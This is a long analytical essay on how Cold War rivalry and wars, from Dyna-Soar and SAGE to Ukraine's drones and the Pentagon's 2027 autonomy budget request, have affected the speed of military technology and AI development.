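Dyna-Soar was a piloted glider that the US Air Force meant to launch on a rocket, fly at the edge of space and land on a runway. EBSCO's *Dyna-Soar Space Plane Is Developed* describes it as a response to Soviet advances such as Sputnik, although it drew on earlier research, including wartime German ideas. Officials disagreed about whether reconnaissance should be its main job. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it in December 1963, after six years and before Boeing had completed a glider.

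Estimates of the cost differ widely. The National Interest's *Mach 18* gives $410 million, with another $373 million and two and a half years needed before the glider could fly. An Air Force history from Edwards AFB gives $853 million but doesn't state which year's dollars it uses. Engineers reused several of the glider's sub-systems in later tests. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *10 December 1963*, the project also directly influenced the Space Shuttle and the X-37, an uncrewed military spaceplane.

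After Dyna-Soar ended, the United States kept looking for a military use for crewed spaceflight. The money went to an orbiting laboratory for military astronauts, which the government cancelled in 1969 before any crew had flown in it. The Air Force had also studied an Aerospaceplane, which would have taken off from a runway and flown into orbit. That project produced designs and component tests before Congress cut off its funds in 1963. The government revived the idea in 1986 as the National Aero-Space Plane. It cost well over $1 billion, and the government dropped it in the early 1990s without building an aircraft. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, but the engineering problems would probably have stopped the project anyway.

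The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an unfinished defence against Soviet missiles, was a far larger gamble. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $30 billion. Its research contributed to later American interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it.

US military research spending roughly doubled between 1981 and 1987, before allowing for inflation. The wider military build-up against the Soviet Union explains this increase better than the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which accounts for only part of it. Spending had already risen steeply before SDI received its first full budget in fiscal year 1985, and SDI made up only about a tenth of the total even in its better-funded years. The doubling is therefore still evidence that rivalry raises investment.

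As with the nuclear bomber, some of the fears behind the research were mistaken. Garthoff recalls that US Air Force intelligence warned in the 1970s and 1980s of future Soviet laser and particle-beam weapons. These warnings contributed to American research that cost much more than the nuclear aircraft had. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, investigators learned that the suspected weapons centre had been working on a nuclear rocket for a mission to Mars.

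A project like SDI can also seem worthwhile to officials who doubt that it will work, because it can serve as a bluff, a use that an unworkable civilian project doesn't have. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) argues that Reagan put pressure on Soviet leaders by overselling the system, even though many people in his own administration did not believe in it. The CIA let Soviet spies take documents suggesting that American scientists had solved the main problems of laser weapons.

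But it is hard to tell whether the bluff changed Soviet behaviour much. Leese notes that the Soviet Union had abandoned a similar laser years earlier. He estimates that the country was already spending 10 to 15 percent of its national product on its armed forces, and gives no figures showing that SDI raised that share.

### SAGE and the first computer networks

The most productive of these programmes began after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, when fear of bombers led the US Air Force to seek a network that could combine radar reports from across the continent, track every aircraft and guide fighters towards intruders. People using telephones and plotting boards could not keep up with jets, and no existing computer was fast and reliable enough to take over the work.

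The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's experimental computer, Whirlwind, began as part of a flight simulator for the Navy, which by 1950 was losing patience with its cost. The Air Force took over much of the funding because it needed a computer for air defence and Whirlwind might do the job. Without the Soviet atomic bomb, Whirlwind might well have ended as an expensive failure.

The resulting system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), opened its first centre in 1958 and covered the continent by the early 1960s. Estimates of its cost start at about $8 billion, more than seven times the cost of the nuclear aircraft. By the time it was complete, the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop. It remained in service against bombers until the early 1980s, though no attack ever tested it.

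SAGE contributed far more to computing than to air defence. It helped to establish magnetic-core memory, interactive screens and long-distance links between computers. Leese describes how SAGE and a similar Navy system brought together military laboratories, universities and companies, and how firms such as IBM and Honeywell turned the results into commercial products. The Navy's system grew out of the difficulty of tracking Japanese suicide aircraft in the Second World War, so rivalry was not the only source of this work.

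Military buyers also sustained the young computing industry. CSIS's *Tech-Politik* argues that Silicon Valley would not exist in its present form without Cold War defence contracts, because the government bought computing technology long before it was commercially viable. It adds that federal money, especially defence money, now matters much less to the industry. In 1950 the threat from a rival could save a computer project that had no other funder, but frontier AI models now have many private funders.

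### ARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

The US Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, soon after Sputnik, and ARPA opened a computing office in 1962. The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted people to work with computers interactively instead of handing in a stack of punched cards and waiting. He and his successors generously funded shared computers and AI research at a few universities, often with no particular weapon in mind.

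One idea ARPA took up was a radical design for communications. In the early 1960s, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation proposed breaking messages into blocks that could each be routed separately through a network, so that damage to one part would not cut off the rest. Baran was worried about nuclear attack, while ARPA mainly wanted to let researchers share computers. No one adopted his approach for several years. On 29 October 1969, ARPA's network linked its first two computers, which were about 560 kilometres apart in California.

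Three weeks later, a new law, the Mansfield Amendment, barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress loosened the wording the following year, but ARPA's managers continued to ask for clearer military uses. The agency became DARPA in 1972, with "Defense" added to its name.

The amendment passed in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry evidently does not guarantee political support for open-ended research. Opposition to the Vietnam War had made many politicians suspicious of the military's influence on universities. The amendment may have moved some research closer to fielding while making it harder to fund work with no clear use yet, as had been the case with early research on shared computers.

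### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year effort to produce intelligent machines for the armed forces at a cost of about $1 billion. The year before, Japan had started its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason with large stores of knowledge. American supporters of Strategic Computing warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. Japan was a US ally, so they feared commercial defeat, and the programme's military purpose came from rivalry with the Soviet Union.

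DARPA chose three applications, partly to give researchers concrete problems and partly to win the support of the military services.

| Application | Goal | What DARPA got |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle, for the Army | Scout across open country without a driver | Test vehicles that followed roads and slowly crossed short stretches of rough ground |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Advise a fighter pilot on threats, tactics and faults | Demonstrations in simulators, but no system in combat aircraft |
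| Battle management, for the Navy | Help commanders assess a situation and choose a plan | Trial software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters |

The Navy software came closest to being fielded. It used orderly data about ships and their readiness, whereas the land vehicle had to recognise shadows, bushes and ditches. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back the applications and put more money into computers with many processors working at once. The programme also supported driverless-vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, which continued after the programme ended.

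Driverless vehicles give a rough idea of how much sooner an invention can arrive if more money is spent on it. In 2005, 12 years after Strategic Computing ended, five of them completed a desert course of more than 200 kilometres in a DARPA race. They had much faster processors and better sensors than the vehicles of the 1980s, many of them developed for civilian markets. The earlier spending trained people and produced ideas, which may have brought the later success sooner, but DARPA could not have bought the missing hardware in 1985 at any price it might have paid.

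Japan's project also fell short. Its main phase ended in 1992 with working experimental machines that had little commercial use. Much like supporters of the nuclear aircraft, DARPA had reacted to a programme that never came close to the success Americans feared.

Assault Breaker, another DARPA programme of the same period, came closer to battlefield use because it required less invention. It combined radar, data processors and missiles to attack tank columns far behind the front. It was also risky, but most of the risk lay in making known technologies work together. According to Leese, some of its components were in production by 1983. Soviet planners had taken it seriously even earlier, after a 1979 war game suggested that their strategy in Europe would fail if the system worked as advertised.

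### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

At the end of the 1960s, the Soviet government decided to base its main family of general-purpose computers on IBM's System/360. The economic plan of 1970 called for a 260 percent increase in computer production, which Soviet industry could not achieve with its own designs. Copying the System/360 gave the Soviets a proven machine and the large body of software already written for it.

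The decision to copy IBM may have slowed invention out of fear of falling behind. Soviet engineers could design good computers, and Sergei Lebedev, who had led the work on the powerful BESM-6, opposed copying IBM. Leese reports that the Soviet Union later abandoned most of its independent computer development and relied increasingly on buying and stealing Western technology. The first Soviet versions of the System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964, appeared around 1972, when IBM was already selling its successor.

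This dependence hurt the Soviet Union more when relations worsened. In the early 1980s the United States tightened controls on computer sales, after the Soviet Union had let much of its own capacity run down. Koubi's model predicts that a laggard will work harder than the leader, but in the model all effort counts as progress towards the same weapon. A laggard that concentrates on copying can narrow the gap without learning how to take the lead.

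But the Soviet computer industry was in trouble long before 1970. Under Stalin, party officials had condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication that included much early computer science, as a capitalist plot. Military secrecy kept civilian engineers from learning about advances, and ministries refused to cooperate. In 1959, the military computing expert Anatoly Kitov proposed that the armed forces share their computers with civilian economic planners. The military rejected the idea, removed him from his post and had him expelled from the party.

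The Soviet Union also built separate networks for air defence, missile defence and space surveillance, even though it was trying to match the centralised SAGE. Fear of the United States did not make the organisations running them work together. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told an American visitor that "we cannot make computers widely available in our society". He gave a political reason, which would have applied whatever computers Soviet factories built.

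The Soviet armed forces continued to order computers of original design for air and missile defence, including the Elbrus series, so the copying mainly affected general-purpose computers. Copying may even have brought working machines into service sooner. A 1973 RAND report, which Leese cites, concluded that purchases, illegal transfers and espionage had narrowed the gap with the United States.

It is also unclear what the Soviet Union would have done without the rivalry. With no Western embargo, it could have bought IBM's machines openly and might have designed even fewer of its own. The decision to copy probably held back original Soviet work on general-purpose computers while making it easier to supply them in large numbers. It is harder to blame the rivalry for this loss of original work, because many of the reasons for copying came from the Soviet economic system.

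### How rivalry changes the odds

As with the Atlas missile, Soviet advances mostly helped Americans get money for ideas they already had. CSIS finds that officials had already drafted nearly all the science and education policies that followed Sputnik. Eisenhower complained that "one had only to say 'moon' or 'missile' and everyone went berserk." The National Science Foundation, a new civilian agency, had also struggled for money until 1955, when it published a study of how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training.

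Easier funding changes the range of likely results as well as the amount spent. Suppose a government starts two projects in calm times and ten during a rivalry, and each project costs $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of working.

| | Two projects | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance that none works | 81 percent | 35 percent |
| Chance that at least two work | 1 percent | 26 percent |
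| Average number of failures | 1.8 | 9 |

The government with a rival is much more likely to get a new weapon, but it also has about a one in three chance of spending $10 billion and getting nothing. Its failures or successes alone are therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is wise. The example assumes that the extra projects are as promising as the first two. If officials fund the best ideas first, the gain from rivalry is smaller.

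The gain also depends on how quickly officials cancel failing projects. Suppose they can identify these halfway through and cancel them at once. Each failure then costs $500 million, and $5 billion pays for about nine projects, with an average of 0.9 successes. A government that lets every failure run to the end needs $10 billion to get an average of one success. If rivalry made failing projects impossible to cancel, it could therefore double a research budget and add almost nothing to the results.

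There is some evidence that great-power rivalry makes large programmes with uncertain payoffs harder to cancel. The clearest example is the American nuclear aircraft, which won a reprieve in 1958 when its supporters used alarm over Soviet technology to reverse a decision officials had already made. Garthoff adds that as long as the programme survived, its backers were reluctant to weaken the case for it by questioning the Soviet threat.

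A strong rival gives a government reasons to drop a weak project when a better one needs the money. Cold War rivalry did not prevent the United States from cancelling its work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson stopped the first plan for a nuclear-powered flight in 1953, and Eisenhower's officials ended a later bomber version in 1956. Kennedy ended the whole programme in March 1961, in a message that also asked Congress for more missiles. According to GAO, the aircraft had to compete for money with other defence projects throughout its life. Ballistic missiles worked and could do much of the aircraft's job.

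Rivalry seems to protect a military mission better than it protects any one machine. The United States cancelled the Air Force's nuclear-powered bomber, but long-range nuclear attack remained a priority. Missile defence research continued after SDI ended, under a new name and with a smaller budget. The danger of endlessly funding a risky AI project is probably greatest where the armed forces badly want the result and have no other way to get it.

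### Which programmes historians study

The projects in this section are not a representative sample of risky military research, because famous successes and expensive failures attract historians. The nuclear aircraft programme left a long audit because it cost $1 billion and produced no plane. A classified project that ended quietly after spending $5 million, or a modest success that became one component of a radar, may have left almost no public record.

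Studies of technological advantage can make the problem worse when they look only at technologies that worked. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) compares early-warning radar, nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft, all of which worked. These cases suit the paper's question of how long an advantage lasts once a country has it, but they cannot show how often a country that seeks an advantage gets one. A reader who estimated that rate from them would be much too optimistic, just as one who relied on the nuclear bomber and Dyna-Soar would be too pessimistic.

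A better test would list every project that several governments started in a given year, including the small and secret ones, follow each to its end, and compare tense periods with calm ones. Nobody has published such a list for the Cold War. The study of defence research budgets by Moretti and colleagues partly avoids the problem because it counts all the defence research money in an industry, whether or not the projects succeeded, but it does not follow individual weapons.

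The timing of decisions within one programme is less open to this kind of bias. Whirlwind was rescued after the first Soviet atomic test, and the nuclear aircraft was reprieved after Sputnik, although only Whirlwind succeeded. Both cases support the view that a rival's progress can bring money to a project in trouble.

It is less certain whether rivalry makes governments more stubborn, because they also persist with doubtful civilian projects. Japan funded the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years and then two more, without any military rival to justify it.

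## How rivalry compares with actual war

Governments at war also pay for weapons that may never work. The American atomic bomb is the most famous case, but it is weaker evidence that war speeds up weapons development than it first appears. The United States started the work while still at peace because it feared a rival, and the countries fighting for survival did not finish a bomb before the war ended.

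### The Manhattan Project

Two chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split. In October 1939, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an unofficial adviser briefed President Roosevelt on a letter from Albert Einstein, who believed that Germany was supporting uranium research and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Roosevelt worried about the money at first, but was persuaded over breakfast the next day. He set up a committee, though the work stayed small for two years.

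The American atomic bomb project grew quickly after the United States entered the war in December 1941. But Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, had sent Roosevelt a report on the bomb ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The chronology in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists Roosevelt's approval in January 1942 as a reply to that report. As with the Atlas missile, the science improved and the sense of danger increased at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the project's growth the war caused.

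Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work, so in May 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientific committee recommended building reactors to make plutonium and three kinds of plant to enrich uranium. The project dropped the centrifuge plant but later added another enrichment method. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes three enrichment technologies running in parallel at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, while Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. By 1945 engineers at Oak Ridge were passing uranium from one plant to the next because no method was good enough alone. Trying the methods one after another would have saved money but probably taken years longer.

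This approach was very expensive. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it.

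The same study compares the bomb with the Apollo programme. Apollo was a civilian project, but Congress agreed to fund it in 1961 after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, so it is a fair example of the spending that rivalry can prompt.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
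| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Time from first approval to success | 3½ years | 8 years |

Peacetime rivalry produced the Apollo programme, which took as large a share of the US economy as the wartime Manhattan Project and lasted much longer. The bomb took less than half as long as the Moon landing, but they were different problems. Both programmes are also famous because they succeeded, so they may not be typical.

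The war also stopped other countries from building a bomb. French scientists did important early work on chain reactions until Germany occupied the country in June 1940. Britain made significant theoretical contributions but could not sustain a full programme while fighting for survival, and eventually sent its scientists to join the American one. Japanese research lost priority as supplies ran short. German scientists were little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than in 1939, though Gosling attributes this partly to the government's failure to settle on a strategy. In the United States, the danger helped to secure government funding, while late entry into the war and an ocean on either side kept factories safe.

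Even so, the bomb was nearly too late. Germany, whose research had prompted the project, surrendered two months before the first test.

### What wartime research contracts left behind

The United States paid for far more wartime research than the bomb. Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) gave contracts to companies and universities for work on radar, fuses, medicines and much else. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the OSRD funded and found that the contracts helped create clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because firms and inventors in a successful place attracted others.

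This is good evidence that a few years of wartime funding can affect invention for decades, but it does not measure how much sooner any weapon arrived. The clusters also kept growing during the Cold War, when defence money went to many of the same places, so rivalry may have helped sustain what the war had started.

Bush reported to the president in July 1945 that the war had also kept about 150,000 students from completing degrees in science and technology and pulled researchers away from basic questions. The OSRD could move fast partly because it drew on knowledge that scientists had built up before the war. A long rivalry leaves time to train the next generation of scientists, as the United States did by funding science education after Sputnik.

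### Rosen on learning in peace and war

Armed forces also have to learn how to use what laboratories develop. The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen thinks they usually do this better in peacetime. In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) counts an innovation as major only if it creates a new combat arm, such as carrier aviation, or greatly changes how an existing one fights, and he classes doing an accepted job better as reform.

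According to Rosen, respected senior officers in peacetime first work out what the next war will look like. They then turn this idea into everyday tasks and make sure that officers who are good at those tasks get promoted. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviators between the world wars. The process takes roughly as long as a junior officer needs to become an admiral, far longer than most great-power wars last.

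War provides plenty of feedback, but a service can learn from it only if it knows what to measure. *Winning the Next War* gives the example of the British Army's tanks in the First World War. The army recognized their value only when it began judging success by how many men it lost for each gain, rather than by how far the front line moved. American submarine crews in the Pacific improved faster, because the Navy replaced cautious commanders with aggressive younger ones. But the Navy was slow to see how badly losing merchant ships was hurting Japan's economy.

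American bombers over Germany needed fighters that could escort them all the way, and extra fuel tanks that the pilot could drop gave the fighters that range. Rosen argues that the Army Air Forces adopted the tanks largely out of desperation, and that they worked as well as they did because the Germans happened to redeploy their own fighters. He concludes that wartime innovation is possible but tends to come too late to matter much.

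Another problem with new technology is that nobody knows what it will cost or what the enemy is building. Rosen recommends developing several prototypes and delaying large purchases until more is known, as the United States did with guided missiles after 1945. A country under attack can rarely wait that long.

Rosen's argument favours peacetime, but it gives rivalry a smaller role than one might expect. The US Navy and Marine Corps prepared for a Pacific war with very poor intelligence about Japan, responding more to geography and the arrival of aircraft than to particular Japanese programmes. His cases are also mostly American and British, and they come from a time when changing a weapon usually meant rebuilding it, whereas software can change overnight.

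### Ukraine and the speed of adaptation

Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, thinks Rosen's limits no longer apply. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), he describes how Ukrainian units began by using commercial drones to make up for Russia's greater numbers. By 2025 Ukraine was making hundreds of thousands of drones a year. Delta, a battlefield information system, combined satellite images, drone video and reports from troops, so units could often hit a target within minutes of spotting it. Small units and volunteers tried ideas, and the government adopted the ones that worked.

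Zhuiko's best evidence is that Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion. A new branch meets Rosen's definition of a major innovation, and two years is much less than a generation. Zhuiko is not neutral, since he last served in the Ukrainian forces' communications directorate, but the date is on public record.

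He also stresses that Ukraine's army was less tolerant of delay because the country's existence was at stake. The United States and China don't face that pressure from each other now. If Ukraine needed that pressure to move as fast as it did, its speed is a poor guide to how fast their rivalry can advance military AI.

Jamming is the clearest example of how fast weapons change in this war. A small attack drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot, and many guided shells need satellite signals, so a jammer can disable either. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the guided Excalibur shell hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6 percent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming.

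Both armies have found ways round jamming. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units soon had their own. The other solution is onboard autonomy. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports that pilots steered the first Lancets, a type of Russian attack drone, but that later versions can recognise targets themselves. A drone with this ability can finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot.

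Much of this rapid change only restores performance that the enemy has taken away. If engineers had found a complete fix for Excalibur after six weeks, the shell would have changed twice in a few months and been as accurate as before. Counting new versions of a weapon therefore exaggerates progress. Onboard autonomy is a more lasting gain, because a drone that can recognise a vehicle is useful even where nobody is jamming it.

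Most of these changes also put existing inventions to new use. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* describes how the scholars Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff distinguish innovation, which develops something new, from adaptation, which adjusts existing means and methods. The drones began as hobbyists' racing models. Missile designers had tried guidance by optical fibre decades earlier. The Lancet's target recognition runs on a small computer module that the American chip company Nvidia sells for civilian robots and cameras.

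Progress on harder problems has been slower. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, in which many drones coordinate an attack without human control, but that the components are maturing quickly. After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine offers very strong evidence that war speeds up fielding, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up invention.

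### What the Iran war changed

The United States fought Iran in 2026, and the clearest official claim so far about what the war changed concerns the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. On 19 May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate subcommittee that the policy "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief reports that he cited as reasons what an adversary could now do and "the lessons we learned in Iran". He said the United States wanted machines that could find mines by themselves in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf.

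The policy, Directive 3000.09, governs how the Pentagon develops and uses autonomous functions in weapons. Looser or faster rules could bring existing systems into service sooner, but they would not make mines easier to detect. Michael was speaking at a hearing on a very large funding request for autonomous weapons, so he had reason to emphasise the need for them. His remarks are evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but it may be some time before anyone can say what the war contributed to military AI.

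In the same answer, he talked about an interceptor in space that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The war had given the Pentagon a narrow task with an obvious use, while the rivalry with China motivated a much more ambitious project that is far less certain to succeed. This fits Rosen's view that war favours work on urgent problems and peacetime leaves room for long-term ones.

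### How smaller wars feed great-power rivalry

The United States and China are not fighting each other, but both can learn from wars such as Russia's war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues include such wars, between a great power and a smaller state, in what they call non-great-power conflict. They argue that this kind of conflict first speeds up the development and spread of military AI and then intensifies competition between great powers. They think the evidence for the first step is strong and describe the second as "real but contested".

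Smaller wars provide data for military AI. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone video since 2022. Developers can use such video to train software to recognise vehicles under camouflage, smoke and poor light, conditions that are hard to stage on a test range. Another Ukrainian system, Avengers, scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. That count may include objects the software misidentified.

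Wars also show whether a system works in combat. An army that has only seen a demonstration cannot know whether the system will survive mud and jamming. By 2018, Russia had tested an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, where the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets. Russian planners had set a goal in 2014 of making 30 percent of their combat power autonomous by 2025, and a few weeks in a real war tested that plan better than several years of exercises would have.

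Lessons that one army learns in war can spread to others. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and develop weapons together. They cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and an agreement for North Korea to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Both examples show close cooperation in making drones but provide little evidence about whether AI software or training data moves between the four countries.

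There is even less evidence that smaller wars create demand among the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues say that armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems as drones proved decisive in Ukraine, citing one commentary. They do not compare budgets before and after particular battles, or armed forces that followed the war closely with those that did not. They concede that much of the investment "may owe little to any particular" demonstration in a smaller war. They also say the war cut development cycles from years to months, but they give no dates for successive versions of a system.

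Rivalry can create demand without war. At a Beijing parade in September 2025, China displayed drones that could fly into battle beside fighter jets, and Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind. In March 2026 the American company Anduril began producing a similar drone, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official told The New York Times, whose report The Indian Express carried, that this was part of an effort to close the gap with China. The drone was already well into development before the parade, so the American reaction can have brought production forward by about three months at most, and Anduril may have been ahead of schedule anyway.

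It is unclear how much Ukraine and the parade each contributed, since an American official who wants more drones can point to both. Some of the acceleration that people attribute to the American-Chinese rivalry probably comes from wars that would have happened without it. But the rivalry affects what the two governments do with the lessons of those wars, since a country with no powerful enemy could watch the same videos from Ukraine and buy very little.

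### What a war over Taiwan could do to AI

A direct war between the United States and China would differ from all of these cases because it could cut off the supply of AI chips. Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. They also estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip-making elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

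Taiwan's share is probably lower now, since its largest chip maker, TSMC, also makes advanced chips in Arizona. The industry association was also campaigning for American subsidies, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. But even a much smaller share would be hard to replace quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and needs specialised machines from a few suppliers.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its annual output, with the loss of chips as a major cause. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how long the fighting lasts and who joins in. They measure lost output, and nobody has published a comparable figure for lost progress in military AI, so the rest of the argument is conjecture.

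Existing chips would keep working, so the damage would grow over time. If the world's stock of AI chips would have doubled every year in peacetime, a complete two-year halt in production would leave it at a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached. That would slow the development of frontier models most, since developers usually train each generation with much more computing power than the last. Drones would be affected less, because many can use older and simpler chips.

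Armed forces could make up for some of the loss by taking over civilian computers. If they used 2 percent of a country's AI chips in peacetime and took 20 percent in a war, they would have ten times as much computing power without any new chips. Military AI development could then speed up for a year or two while AI development as a whole slowed down. Moving engineers from commercial laboratories to military work would have a similar effect.

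Both countries would also urgently need missiles, ships and ammunition, and making them would compete with data centres for electricity, electronics and skilled labour. Britain and Japan faced this kind of choice in the Second World War, and neither built an atomic bomb before it ended. The United States did, but it never had to rebuild its laboratories after an air raid.

In a war between the United States and China, the largest data centres would be tempting targets for sabotage or cyberattack because they are few, easy to find on satellite images and dependent on outside power. The risk of nuclear war might deter missile strikes on either country's mainland, but such strikes could destroy in a night computers that would take years to replace while Taiwan's factories were closed.

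The length of the war would matter as much as its intensity. In a war of a few weeks, both sides would fight with what they had and change little except software. A war of several years would leave time to develop new weapons, but by then the chip shortage would be at its worst.

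## What the United States and China are spending and fielding

By early December 2026, the Pentagon had asked for a very large increase in spending on drones and military AI, but Congress had not approved it. Outsiders can distinguish what U.S. officials requested, what Congress approved, what the Pentagon ordered and what troops received, and the four differ greatly. China publishes no figure for military AI at any of these stages.

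### The American request for 2027

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every branch of the US military to adopt AI and said they needed to "accelerate like hell", according to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian's *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report. His strategy called for the military to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This is a goal for fielding, since companies would already have developed the models.

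Most of the new money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and buys drones and other uncrewed systems. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

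The comparison greatly exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*) that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" under common oversight for the first time, including training and maintenance. Some of the money would therefore pay for work that other offices used to fund. The previous year's request for autonomous systems across the Pentagon was more than $13 billion, so a fairer estimate of the increase is about fourfold.

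DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money, but could spend it in two. That comes to about $27 billion a year if spread evenly over two years, or about $11 billion a year over five. The five-year figure is less than the previous year's request, though the two requests may not cover the same things.

Most of the money would not pay for better AI either. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* gives this breakdown of $53.6 billion of the request:

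| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32 percent |
| Stopping enemy drones | 14.4 | 27 percent |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25 percent |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8 percent |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8 percent |

Only the collaborative autonomy line, which covers machines that work together with little human direction, is plainly about AI. Some systems in the first line will have AI on board, but others may be little more than remote-controlled aircraft. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst quoted in the Russian news article *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* (Newsinfo.ru), notes that the word "drone" covers both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft.

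The Pentagon separately requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, presumably mostly data centres. This could do more for military use of frontier models than anything in the DAWG request, but it has attracted much less attention.

### What Congress has approved

The Pentagon put nearly all of this money into a separate $350 billion package that it hoped Congress would pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some kinds of spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the $53.6 billion for drones and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure in that package. That leaves about $1 billion of the DAWG request in the regular budget.

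The package met resistance within the president's own party. In June 2026 Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option". House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the House adopted that plan by two votes (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). The Senate did not vote on such a plan before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January. By 2 December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* described the package as apparently at a dead end.

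Congress had not passed the regular defence budget either. A temporary law funded the government until 11 December, and the House and Senate were working from different bills.

| Stage | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $226 million |
| Requested for 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | An additional $3 billion |
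| Full-year funding enacted for 2027 by early December | None |

The House Appropriations Committee's figure is more than four times what DAWG received for 2026, and the Senate's is more than thirteen times. So Congress seems willing to speed up investment in drones, though by much less than the Pentagon wants.

The Pentagon may try to make up the difference itself. Emil Michael, its head of research, said in June that it would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect funding for cheap autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). A willingness to cut ships or aircraft would be better evidence of urgency than a request for extra money, because the services would lose something they value. But the Pentagon was still seeking the whole package when Michael spoke, so he also had a reason to make the alternative sound painful.

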